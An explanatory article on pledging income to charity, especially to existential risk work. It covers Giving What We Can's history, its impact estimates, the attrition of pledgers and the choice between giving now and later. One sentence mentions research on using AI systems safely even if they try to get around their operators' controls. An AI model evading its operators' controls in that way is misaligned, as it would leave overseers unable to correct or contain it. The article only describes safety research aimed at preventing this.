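# Pledging income to existential risk charities and choosing between them

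## What is a giving pledge, and what do existential risk charities do?

A giving pledge is a public promise to donate a stated share of one's income, wealth or business proceeds to charity. Giving What We Can, an organisation that began in Oxford in 2009, runs the 10% Pledge, in which people promise to give at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities until they retire. Almost 11,500 people had signed it by November 2026, according to the news site Infobae. Pledgers choose the recipients themselves, and some choose existential risk charities, which try to prevent human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. These charities mostly work on the dangers of engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence.

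### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as a risk that could end Earth's intelligent life too early or permanently destroy most of its potential. The two world wars and the Spanish flu fall well short of this definition, and Bostrom points out that they barely show on a graph of world population.

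*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why defining such a catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. A nuclear war could leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime with powerful technology could control the whole world permanently. People would still exist in either case, but most of the value of the future would be lost.

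Donors who put these risks ahead of, say, malaria usually do so because of how much future there is to lose. Bostrom takes over a thought experiment from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to the 99% war is the bigger loss. Parfit thought the death of the last 1% was far worse, because every later generation goes with them. Bostrom then puts a number on those generations. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people can live on it at any one time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Suppose someone lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

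10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. For comparison, University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022) put the giving of Giving What We Can's members to the Against Malaria Foundation at $8.6 million, enough to save about 2,000 lives by the estimates of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Both numbers in Bostrom's multiplication can be disputed. The 10¹⁶ matters only if lives that have not yet begun count in full. Greaves notes that this follows naturally from adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly from "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not support it either, and some writers think human extinction would be a net gain for other animals. Greaves adds that people who hold such views would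 probably still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, so the concept is still of some use to them.

The 10⁻⁸ is the harder number for a donor to use, because Bostrom assumes that reduction and calculates its value. His argument gives no reason to think that any particular organisation achieves it, so a donor who fully accepts the argument still has to find one that does.

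### How the pledge came to include existential risk

The pledge was originally about poverty. In 1972, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we ought also to give up comforts to save lives in distant countries. AFP, in The Standard, traces the intellectual roots of effective altruism to this argument. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, read Singer as a student. He told Matthews, in *This man has donated at least 10% of his salary to charity*, that he looked into how much he needed to live on and how many lives the rest could save, and that others then began asking how they could join him.

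Ord launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with his wife Bernadette Young, then a physician in training, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. It had 23 members at the start, including Singer and the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer. They pledged a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could most effectively fight poverty in developing countries.

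The pledge's wording changed twice in 2014, according to *GWWC Pledge History* (2023), for which Jeff Kaufman, himself a pledger, checked archived copies of the website. Between February and June, the organisation changed the commitment from fighting poverty to helping people in developing countries, "now and in the years to come". Kaufman notes that pledgers could then fund work against extinction, but only if they thought the benefits to people in developing countries were enough to justify it. Around the end of the year, the organisation replaced the reference to developing countries with "to improve the lives of others". This removed that condition and also allowed pledgers to give to animal charities.

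The later change was the one people argued about. *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge?* (Hutchinson, 2014) set out the organisation's reasons. Books by Singer and MacAskill were about to bring newcomers to effective altruism, and the staff wanted one concrete commitment everyone in the movement could share, whatever cause they favoured. Hutchinson expected little difference for donors worried about the long-term future, since some members already gave to prevent future catastrophes and the existing text allowed it.

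A respondent named Gregory was strongly opposed. He wrote that almost all morally serious people agree that helping those in desperate poverty is good, whereas existential risk and animal welfare have "much poorer common sense credentials". He worried that the fight against poverty would become a façade, kept up by people who privately thought other causes mattered more. Hutchinson answered that the organisation could admit that other causes might be very effective without weakening its message, and that it planned to keep evaluating only poverty charities.

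That plan did not last, and by 2022 a staff member was telling the University of Oxford that the focus had widened to animal welfare and the long-term future. Gregory predicted this change better than Hutchinson did, but "façade" seems too strong, because the Giving What We Can page that invites people to sign still opens with extreme poverty and child deaths. Ord himself gave to both kinds of cause. Matthews reports that by 2020 he had given £126,128, or 26.6% of his earnings, to global poverty charities, and that the advances and royalties from his book on existential risk, more than £150,000, went to groups working on humanity's long-term future.

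### What a pledger promises today

People who sign Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* state that part of their income can do a significant amount of good and that they could live well enough on less. They promise, for life or until retirement, to give at least a tenth of their earnings to the organisations that can do the most with the money "to improve the lives of others". They also declare that they make this promise freely, openly and sincerely. The pledge no longer includes the words about the years to come, which first brought existential risk within its scope. This makes little difference, since the organisation now has a giving option for catastrophic risks.

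Income normally means gross salary, wages or self-employed earnings, but Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* allows pledgers to use their income after tax if their donations are not tax-deductible. This matters more for existential risk than for malaria. Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* allows pledgers to support a lobbying group, a charity that has not yet registered, or an individual with a promising research project, and such gifts often bring no tax relief. Under a 10% pledge, someone who earns $60,000 and keeps $45,000 after tax would owe $6,000 if the donation is deductible and could give $4,500 if it is not. Pledgers can also add a share of their wealth, at least 1%, and each year owe the larger of the income and wealth amounts. With $1 million in savings and a 1% wealth pledge,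 the same person would owe $10,000.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as income. In *What should income mean in pledging?* (2017), Kaufman asked how to treat the stock he received as part of his pay at Google, since the rules then covered salary and wages but not investment income. Current advice is to follow the spirit of the pledge and define a tenth of income in whatever way makes sense. According to Giving What We Can, students owe nothing on money that supports them through their studies, though by convention they give 1% of their spending money.

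The term "highly effective" is looser than it sounds. Giving What We Can describes effective charities as ones that tend to choose unusually promising interventions, plan with scientific evidence and look for ways to increase their impact, and it claims that the best can easily do 100 times as much good per dollar as a typical charity. But the pledge's rule is that donors must sincerely believe the recipient offers the most effective way to improve others' lives, and enforcement is left to their conscience. As Hutchinson pointed out, this is stricter than thinking a charity effective, which nearly every donor does. A donor who honestly believes an AI safety laboratory meets this standard can count a gift to it, but not a gift made out of gratitude to the hospice that nursed their mother.

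### Other pledges

Giving What We Can offers three further pledges, listed in its *What is the Pledge?* Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, and the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, have names that are easy to confuse with Giving What We Can's, but they are separate from it.

| Pledge | Who promises | What they promise | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
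| 10% Pledge | Any individual | At least 10% of income until retirement | Morally only |
| Trial Pledge | Any individual | At least 1% of income, for six months to five years | Morally only |
| Further Pledge | Any individual | All income above an allowance they set themselves | Morally only |
| Company Pledge | A company | At least 10% of profits | Morally only |
| Founders Pledge | An entrepreneur | A share of the personal proceeds from selling their company | Legally, if the sale happens |
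| Giving Pledge | A billionaire | At least half of their wealth, in life or by will | Morally only |

Giving What We Can's *Is a giving pledge legally binding?* describes its pledges as promises that people should make seriously but can revoke and later renew. Pledges differ both in legal force and in when the money is given. Someone with a salary who pledges 10% can give this year. An entrepreneur whose company fails owes Founders Pledge nothing, and a billionaire can fulfill the Giving Pledge through a will, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which is also a voluntary and revocable pledge.

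### Where the money can go

Existential risk charities do different kinds of work. Some do technical research. Redwood Research in California, for example, looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems try to get around their operators' controls. Others work on policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI researches what governments and companies should require, and advocacy groups lobby for particular laws.

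In biosecurity, SecureBio sequences genetic material from sewage to try to detect a new pathogen before many people fall ill. Kaufman, who traced the history of the pledge, directs SecureBio's detection work, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington works to secure nuclear material and reduce the chance of nuclear war. Training programmes try to increase the number of people who can do all this work. One, MATS, places newcomers to AI safety with an experienced researcher for some months.

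A donor who does not want to choose between charities can give to a fund, where a grantmaker decides. In *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, Giving What We Can offers to pool donations and pass them on every quarter for work on AI, pandemics and nuclear security, with advice from specialist grantmakers. Much larger grantmakers work alongside such funds. Transformer's figures imply that Coefficient Giving, which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given away around $4 billion across all its causes.

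These fields differ greatly in size. Giving What We Can has sketched what the world could do if the richest 1% gave a tenth of their income. It allots $1.5 billion to a dramatic increase in AI safety funding, $6 billion to quadrupling philanthropic funding for nuclear security, and $297 billion to the systems needed to prevent pandemics. The sums are rough and come from a page meant to recruit pledgers, but a few million dollars would cover a much larger share of the AI target than of the pandemic target.

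### What a donation changes

During the 2014 consultation, several people said they would take the broader pledge because it matched what they already did or planned to do. A commenter on Hutchinson's proposal replied that signing them up would therefore lead to little extra giving. The commenter was considering the pledge's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and the same question applies to every donation.

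Suppose the pledger with $6,000 gives it to a charity that runs a research fellowship on a budget of $500,000. A foundation has already decided to cover any shortfall, so the charity would have raised the same sum and supported the same research without her. Her counterfactual effect on the charity is zero, however good the fellowship is. Her gift leaves the foundation with $6,000 to spend on something else. The value of her gift depends on what that is, and she will not learn that from the charity's annual report.

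Suppose instead that the foundation is not involved. The budget pays for ten fellows at an average of $50,000 each, so $6,000 would seem to pay for 12% of a place. But her donation is marginal, meaning that it adds to money the charity already has, and its effect can differ from the average. If the ten places are already paid for and there is no prospect of an eleventh, her money may buy slightly better computers. If the charity is exactly $6,000 short of funding an eleventh place, the whole place may depend on her donation.

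A charity's room for more funding is how much extra money it can use well. Say the charity turned away four applicants as good as the ten it accepted. It could spend another $200,000 before it had to accept weaker applicants or find another use for the money. Health charities face the same limit. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* reports that the marginal cost of saving a child's life may rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years as donations from AI founders arrive. Funders buy the cheapest measures first, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines, so each additional life costs more to save. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving regards the rise as good news.

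To connect the fellowship to a lower risk of extinction, the charity still needs a theory of change, a chain of steps from the donation to the outcome. For example, the fellows might learn to do useful research, they might find jobs in the field, their work might produce a method that makes AI systems safer, and the companies that build the systems might adopt it. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of succeeding once the one before it has, the whole chain has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴). The counterfactual question also applies at every step. A fellow who would have found the same job without the fellowship adds nothing to its effect, even if she goes on to do excellent work.

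## How much do pledgers give, do they keep giving, and how much reaches existential risk work?

Giving What We Can has claimed more than 12,000 pledgers on its website, but the press figure is almost 11,500. A rough count supports the lower figure for the 10% Pledge alone. In *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, Whitfield (2025) examined the records of about 8,100 people who had pledged before 2023. The number of 10% Pledges then rose by a net 1,347 over 2023 and 2024. About 900 people pledged in 2024, and Giving What We Can reports that new pledges grew by 24% in 2025, which implies about 1,100 that year. The total would then be roughly 10,600 at the end of 2025 and, at the same pace, about 11,500 ten months later.

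This count excludes Trial Pledges, and people took 1,259 of those in 2023 and 2024 alone. The higher number could be due to trial pledgers, a later date or the inclusion of people who have resigned, but it is unclear which.

### What pledgers give in a year

According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, a community of roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers records more than $80 million a year with the organisation. Much of this money comes from people who have never pledged but use its donation platform, and from a handful of very rich pledgers who give millions, rather than from pledgers giving a tenth of their salary. After Whitfield excluded four pledgers who each averaged over $1 million a year, the remaining pledge donations came to $66.7 million over 2023 and 2024, or about $33 million a year.

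Most of that comes from a minority of pledgers. The table shows what people who pledged before 2023 recorded for that year. It leaves out about thirty of the largest donors, whom Whitfield surveyed separately.

| Recorded giving for 2023 | Pledgers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Over $25,000 | 182 | $10.95 million |
| $5,000 to $25,000 | 929 | $9.68 million |
| Up to $5,000 | 1,726 | $2.97 million |
| Nothing | 5,274 | $0 |

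About 2% of these pledgers gave 46% of the money, and 65% (more than 5,000 people) recorded no donations. The average was about $8,300 among those who recorded a donation and about $2,900 across all pledgers. Differences in income would make some pledgers' donations much larger than others' even if everyone gave exactly a tenth, but they don't explain why so many pledgers recorded none.

### How many keep giving

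To measure attrition, Whitfield took people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023 and counted how many recorded any donation in each year after pledging. A curve that falls quickly and then levels off fits the data well:

P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

P(t) is the share of pledgers who record a donation t years after their first year. It starts at 59% and falls toward 27.8%, with the gap shrinking by 48% a year, so the share is 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. Recent pledgers who keep recording donations give about the same amount each year, roughly $8,500.

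Giving What We Can was more optimistic in its 2020–2022 evaluation, which concluded that the average pledger's giving held steady because people who continued gave more each year, making up for those who stopped. Whitfield had more data and excluded people who pledged between 2009 and 2012, whose donation growth seemed atypical of later pledgers. Giving What We Can now thinks that attrition is faster than Whitfield's curve implies, but that people who stay increase their donations over time.

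It also found that people who begin with a Trial Pledge and then take the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average pledger. This may be because the trial filters people out rather than because it makes them more persistent, since someone who tries giving 3% for a year and dislikes it will probably never take the 10% Pledge.

The estimate of lifetime giving depends heavily on the assumption that the curve levels off. Whitfield had ten years of data and projected donations over 35 years, from an average pledging age of about 30 to retirement at 65. Summed over that period, P(t) comes to about 10.4 years of recorded giving per pledger, of which 9.7 come from the 27.8% assumed to be permanent. If 3% of that group stopped recording each year, the total would fall to about 6.7 years, and recorded lifetime giving would fall from $88,000 to about $57,000. Whitfield acknowledges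 that the share may drop again later, but assumes that possible increases in what the remaining pledgers give would roughly offset any such drop.

### Whether non-recorders still give

Giving What We Can encourages pledgers to record their donations but does not require it, and some pledgers say they have kept giving for years without reporting anything. Donors to existential risk work may be especially likely to leave donations unreported. Giving What We Can automatically records donations made through its platform, but donors who fund an individual researcher or a project that is not a registered charity have to add the gift by hand.

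Recorded giving can also be too high. A pledger could enter a monthly donation once, and it would keep appearing every month until they deleted the entry, even if they had cancelled the payment. About 20% of the pledge donations on record for 2023 and 2024 were recurring entries. A very preliminary analysis suggested that correcting for them could reduce recorded lifetime giving by 20% or more. Giving What We Can now asks pledgers to confirm these entries every year.

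Whitfield surveyed 475 pledgers who had no recorded donations for 2023, and 48 replied. Twenty confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities, and 28 said the record was wrong. By Whitfield's account, the average unrecorded amount was about $4,500 per respondent. If that held for all non-recorders, almost $25 million in donations would be missing, more than the total recorded by everyone in the table above. Whitfield thought this implausible and suspected that people who had given were much more willing to answer.

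Fifty of the people who had ignored the survey were then contacted, and half of them received a follow-up on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure for their 2023 donations, and all six said zero. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount. Most who replied said they intended to give in future or had lacked the income to give that year.

Six answers are so few that, even from a random sample, they would be compatible with up to 46% of the group having given something. Whitfield argues that the true share is probably much closer to zero, since people who had given would find the question easier to answer than people who had not. If nobody who ignored the original survey gave anything, only about 5% of non-recorders donated, and about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. These estimates are probably somewhat too low, because people also ignore surveys for ordinary reasons,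 such as never opening the email, but they still seem much better than one that adds $25 million.

A year without donations does not always break the pledge, since someone with no income owes nothing. But these results give some support to a critic's complaint about the number of pledgers on Giving What We Can's website. The critic suggested that visitors probably assume nearly all of these people are keeping their pledge, when perhaps a third are. The organisation replied that the website only states how many people have taken the pledge. That is accurate, but the table's count of roughly 2,800 people who recorded a donation is more useful for estimating how much money the pledge moves to charity.

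### How $100,000 becomes $15,000

Giving What We Can estimates that the average pledger donates about $100,000 before retiring, and credits itself with about $15,000 of this. To get the first figure, Whitfield multiplied average yearly giving among people who record donations by the 10.4 years calculated above:

$8,491 × 10.4 ≈ $88,200.

The rest is a series of adjustments, for which Whitfield's best guess uses the values that seemed most likely and the conservative version uses values a reasonable sceptic might choose.

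| Step | Best guess | Amount left | Conservative | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lifetime donations | | $88,199 | | $88,199 |
| Add unrecorded donations | × 1.14 | $100,600 | × 1.00 | $88,199 |
| Discount later donations | 3.5% a year | $60,960 | 5% a year | $44,672 |
| Keep donations to highly effective charities | × 0.77 | $47,192 | × 0.50 | $22,425 |
| Keep donations caused by Giving What We Can | × 0.33 | $15,446 | × 0.26 | $5,824 |

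The adjustment for unrecorded donations comes mainly from surveys in which pledgers checked their own records, and a few people can change it substantially. In one survey, 14 pledgers who had each recorded $5,000 or less turned out to have given $182,540 in total, compared with $27,900 on record. They accounted for more than half of the correction from that survey.

The time discount reflects the idea that charities can usually do more with money now than with the same money later. Whitfield took the 3.5% rate from the British government's guidance on public spending. At that rate, a dollar given in twenty years counts as 49 cents today.

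Whitfield counted a charity as highly effective if Giving What We Can recommended or supported it, if an evaluator such as GiveWell or Founders Pledge recommended it, or if it played an important part in promoting effective giving. Among the 100 organisations that received the most from pledgers, 91% of the money went to charities that qualified, compared with only 52% in a random sample of 30 smaller recipients. Whitfield also assumed that unrecorded donations were half as likely to qualify, which brought the overall figure to 77%.

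The conservative 50% counts only charities that Giving What We Can recommended that year. It fell from 67% in the previous evaluation, probably partly because the organisation cut its list from more than 20 charities and 10 funds in 2023 to five of each in 2024, though leaving the list did not make the charities worse. This test is a particularly weak guide to existential risk work, where a small research project may have no recommendation because nobody has evaluated it. The $15,000 excludes gifts to such projects, however useful their research is.

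The largest reduction comes from accounting for what donors would have given anyway. Whitfield asked donors how much they would have given if they had never encountered Giving What We Can. People cannot really know this, and those grateful to the organisation may credit it with too much. For people who did not answer, Whitfield assumed half as much influence as for those who did, and admits having no strong reason for choosing a half.

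Larger donors credited the organisation with less of their giving. One survey divided recorded donations into five equal parts, from the largest donors to the smallest:

| Average given in 2023 | Share that respondents credited to Giving What We Can |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | 41% |
| $43,000 | 39% |
| $19,000 | 60% |
| $9,700 | 67% |
| $3,200 | 68% |

In the separate survey of the biggest pledgers, the share was about 14% after adjusting for non-response. Two respondents gave more than $1 million a year on average, and both said that Giving What We Can had not affected how much they gave, so Whitfield excluded the four pledgers above that level. This may be because people with a fortune to give away have probably been thinking about philanthropy for other reasons. Larger donors were also more likely to answer the surveys, which may distort the comparison. In 2025, several pledgers who now give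 at least $1 million a year told Giving What We Can that it does affect how much they give, so excluding everyone above that level may have been too strict.

Charities receive about $100,000 from the average pledger, spread over many years. The $15,000 figure is lower because Giving What We Can discounts money that arrives late or goes to charities outside its standard, and excludes money the donor would have given anyway. Other organisations can also count some of the same $15,000. If a donor needed both GiveWell and Giving What We Can to start giving, Giving What We Can counts the whole donation, and GiveWell could reasonably do the same.

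### Three evaluations of the organisation

Giving What We Can uses the value of a pledge to calculate its giving multiplier, the number of dollars it causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. In *Our impact*, the organisation accepts that if the multiplier were below 1, its funders would do more good by giving to those charities directly. It has estimated the multiplier three times. The table's pledge count for 2025 and spending per pledge are calculated from its figures.

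| | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess multiplier | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| Spending per year | $0.76 million | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| New 10% Pledges per year | about 1,200 | about 700 | about 1,100 |
| Spending per new 10% Pledge | about $630 | about $2,800 | about $2,100 |
| Credited value of a 10% Pledge | $24,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

For 2023–2024, Whitfield credited Giving What We Can with $20.4 million from pledges and $7.0 million from other donors. The pledge figure is the average of two estimates: what existing pledgers gave in those years because of the organisation, and what new pledgers would give over their lifetimes because of it. Adding the two together would count the same donations twice. Whitfield then subtracted $3.9 million for the donations that staff could have made if they had taken better-paid jobs, and divided by spending:

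($20.4 million + $7.0 million − $3.9 million) ÷ $3.9 million ≈ 6.

Applying every conservative assumption at once gives a multiplier of 0.9. Whitfield considers that combination very unlikely, and one of the assumptions, that staff could earn four times as much elsewhere and would give away half, looks especially harsh. If they could earn only twice as much, as in the best guess, the conservative multiplier would be about 1.9. Several outsiders have told the organisation that even the best guess overstates what its staff could earn. Still, the conservative multiplier for 2020–2022 was 9, so the case for funding Giving What We Can had become noticeably less secure.

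Higher spending explains most of the multiplier's fall from 30 to 6. Whitfield calculates that it would have been about 17 if yearly costs had stayed at their 2020–2022 level. Higher costs therefore cut the multiplier by a factor of nearly three, and everything else by a factor of less than two. Giving What We Can had hired more people and paid to separate from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures.

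Part of the remaining fall was also real, because fewer people pledged as the wider effective altruism movement grew more slowly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Whitfield estimates that this reduced the value from pledges by about 30%. The rest came from changes in method. The new model of attrition reduced the value from pledges by about 20%. A stricter rule, which excluded non-pledgers who gave $140,000 or more in a year, roughly halved the value from non-pledgers. Whitfield thinks some of these corrections should also apply to the earlier period, so the multiplier of 30 was probably too high.

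Existing pledgers gave about $9.3 million a year because of Giving What We Can in 2020–2022, and about $9.6 million a year in 2023–2024. But the estimated future giving of new pledgers fell from $29.8 million a year to $10.8 million.

In 2025, the organisation estimated that it had produced $16 million for highly effective charities at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 per dollar spent, up from $6. It attributes the improvement to growth, with 24% more new 10% Pledges and 43% more new Trial Pledges. But it also raised its estimate of a Trial Pledge's value from about $2,000 to $5,000, so part of the increase may again reflect the method. The inputs are so uncertain that a $1 difference is weak evidence of improvement.

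### Outside estimates

All three multipliers are averages over past spending. Someone deciding whether to fund Giving What We Can needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. In *GWWC's giving multiplier*, the charity research group CEARCH estimated this at about 13 for 2025, with high uncertainty. CEARCH thought that Giving What We Can had left out important variables and estimated others poorly. Its estimate is not directly comparable with the organisation's 7, because it is a forecast and measures donations to GiveWell's top charities, which work on global health.

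Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, noted in the discussion under Whitfield's *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (2026) that the estimated value of a pledge had changed far less than the multiplier. Grilo asked whether the multiplier had fallen overwhelmingly because each pledge cost more to obtain. Whitfield largely agreed, and added that costs had been unusually low in 2020–2022.

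Grilo also suggested using the organisation's planned expansion as a test. If it spends much more in 2026 and the average multiplier drops well below 7, the additional spending must have achieved less than the rest. Another commenter pointed out that new spending may take more than a year to produce pledges, and both Grilo and Whitfield accepted this. Similar comparisons of past figures are misleading. Between the 2020–2022 and 2023–2024 evaluations, spending rose and estimated value fell, which taken literally would mean that each extra dollar destroyed value. Between 2023–2024 and 2025, the same calculation gives about $12 of value for every extra dollar. Neither result is a credible estimate of marginal effect, because pledge growth and the methods also changed.

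The two also disagreed about what multiplier to aim for. Grilo argued that an organisation should keep expanding until its last dollar raises only one dollar for effective charities, because stopping earlier leaves worthwhile opportunities unused. Whitfield said that Giving What We Can aims for a multiplier of 5 even on additional activities, partly because it counts every charity that meets its standard equally, whatever the cause. Someone who thinks one cause matters far more than the others would calculate a lower multiplier.

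### What this means for existential risk

This caveat matters especially to donors who care mainly about existential risk, because none of the totals above is specific to it, and a dollar given for mosquito nets raises the multiplier as much as a dollar given for AI safety research.

Whitfield sorted donations into five causes: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, global catastrophic risk, climate change, and movement building for effective giving and effective altruism. Global catastrophic risk is the closest to existential risk, though it can also include disasters from which humanity would recover. The sorting is too rough to give a firm dollar figure for existential risk work. It covers the largest recipients and only a small random sample of the others. It also leaves out the richest donors and any money that went to an unnamed recipient or into a donor-advised fund, an account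 from which the donor can make grants later. One excluded gift, an anonymous $10 million donation to a climate fund, would have dramatically changed the split by cause among non-pledgers.

Pledgers other than the four largest recorded giving about $33 million a year in 2023 and 2024, or about $38 million with Whitfield's adjustment for unrecorded donations. As an illustration, if between a tenth and a quarter of the $38 million went to existential risk charities, they would receive $3.8 million to $9.5 million a year. Even a full year's $38 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving appears to have distributed over its lifetime.

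The share of donations that goes to existential risk also determines whether someone who values only those donations should fund Giving What We Can itself. Each dollar given to the organisation raises $7 on average, so more than a seventh of the money raised, or about 14%, would have to go to existential risk before she did better by funding Giving What We Can than by giving directly to an existential risk charity. This assumes that the organisation influences existential risk donors as much as other donors. Whitfield did not estimate the counterfactual effect separately for each cause, so the true threshold could be higher or lower.

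## Is it better to give a fixed share every year or to save and give later?

Someone who takes the 10% Pledge commits to giving a tenth of each year's income and, in practice, gives it around the time they earn it. A donor who cares about existential risk could doubt that a tenth is the right amount. They could also doubt the timing, since giving evenly over a career makes sense only if money can do about as much good in 2050 as in 2027.

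### Why people promise a fixed share

Singer's drowning child argument doesn't imply that people should give any particular percentage of their income. In its strong form, people should keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something as important as the harm it prevents. In its moderate form, they may stop once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. A well-paid engineer could give away a third of her salary before reaching the moderate limit, while a parent on a low wage might reach it well before a tenth. The argument also assumes that the donor can prevent the harm. A donor to an existential risk charity has to judge whether this is true, whereas someone beside a pond can see that they can save the child.

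Ord's promise was closer to Singer's argument than the 10% Pledge is. He promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year and expected to give about £1 million over his career, according to *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. On a salary of £60,000, Ord's rule means giving £40,000, while the 10% Pledge means giving £6,000. The smaller request raises more money if it persuades at least seven times as many people, which seems likely. A tenth is also familiar from religious tithing, and most people on a professional salary in a rich country can afford it without living very differently.

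Pledging in advance gives people some protection against becoming reluctant to give later. Spending tends to rise with salary, and giving away a tenth of their income can feel like a loss by the time people can easily afford it. Students who pledge decide before they have the money. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a student in 2010 when he became the 43rd person to sign. The protection is far from complete, since only about 29% of pledgers still record a donation five years after their first year, and it is hard to know how many would have kept giving without a pledge.

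A public promise may also persuade other people to give. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have signed, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported by Infobae. Some may have followed their colleagues, but many early employees were already interested in effective altruism, so the number is weak evidence that public pledges persuade others. Publicity can also backfire. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was signatory number 1,888. After his fraud conviction, Giving What We Can decided that he had broken the community's rules and removed his name from its public list.

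### Objections to promising a tenth

The 10% figure is arbitrary, and a flat share is harder on people with lower incomes. A pledger who earns $30,000 has $27,000 left, while one who earns $300,000 has $270,000. But an arbitrary rule can be useful if the alternative is to decide again every December, when it is easy to find a reason to give less. Kaufman, who normally gives 50%, writes in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that deciding how much to donate is usually straightforward. The 10% Pledge also sets only a minimum, so richer pledgers can give more.

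A more serious worry is that a promise made at 22 binds someone who will know much more at 50. The pledge reduces this problem by leaving the choice of charity open. Someone who signed in 2015 and gave to malaria charities can switch to biosecurity without breaking the pledge, and can resign if giving a tenth turns out to have been a mistake. But the easier it is to resign, the less the pledge protects against later reluctance to give, because people who want to keep their money can usually find a respectable reason for resigning.

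Some people have already given up a lot of income to work on existential risk. An engineer who leaves a $200,000 job for a $90,000 job at an AI safety charity gives up $110,000 a year, more than five times the $20,000 that a 10% pledge would have required in her old job. The pay cut lowers the amount she owes to $9,000, but it doesn't count as a donation.

This can seem unfair, especially since Giving What We Can accounts for its own staff's forgone pay when it calculates its multiplier. But a stricter rule makes practical sense because nobody can check a hypothetical salary. The engineer might have lost her old job or left it anyway, and anyone who could imagine a better-paid career could claim to have met the pledge without giving anything. Still, she has already contributed by taking lower pay, so she has less reason to pledge than her former colleagues do. Good reasons for her to sign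 would be that she can spare another $9,000 or wants to set an example.

### When waiting does more good

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that they invest the money for 200 years. By 1990, Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia had $2.3 million. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) applies the same idea to an imaginary donor, Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as possible. She can give it away now or invest it in the stock market and give in ten years. The comparison depends on three factors:

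impact of waiting ÷ impact of giving now = investment return × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money still goes to high-impact work after ten years. It falls if someone takes the money or the people in charge change their priorities. The change in cost-effectiveness is how much more or less a dollar can do at the best charities available by then. It rises if researchers discover better ways to help and falls if other donors have already funded the best opportunities.

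Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that Mary would do more good by waiting. On average, it estimated that waiting would do nine times as much good as giving now, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times. To see how the average can be so high, suppose her money doubles and 90% of it is still used as she intended. If charities become half as cost-effective, waiting does 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as much good, slightly less than giving now. If researchers find something ten times better, it does 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18 times as much. The average of these two cases is about nine, and almost all of it comes from the second case.

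The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on the hope of a large discovery. Founders Pledge based this on a survey of experts, most of whom expected learning to outweigh everything that might make charities less cost-effective. It acknowledges that its sample and method had important limitations. For donors who want to help people alive today, whose options researchers have studied for much longer, the average ratio was only 2.1 and waiting had a 50% chance of being better. Even for long-term donors, Founders Pledge did not confidently claim that waiting is better, but thought it plausible enough that its members should consider it.

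Waiting also has a benefit that the ten-year model leaves out. The donor can watch for an unusually good opportunity and fund it when it comes, even if ten years haven't passed. She couldn't do that if she had already given the money.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has argued for waiting much longer than a decade. In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that money growing at 7% a year roughly doubles every decade and grows about 1,000-fold in a century. Later donors will also know more. Someone giving in 1820 could not have chosen mosquito nets, since nobody knew how malaria spread. And if the future is long, it would be a coincidence if money mattered most now.

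High investment returns don't prove that waiting is better, because the cost of doing good may rise just as fast. But returns are high partly because most people would rather have things now than later. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. The cost of improving someone's welfare would then rise by only about 5% a year, so a donor who cares equally about people now and next year could do about 2% more good by waiting a year.

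### When money comes too late

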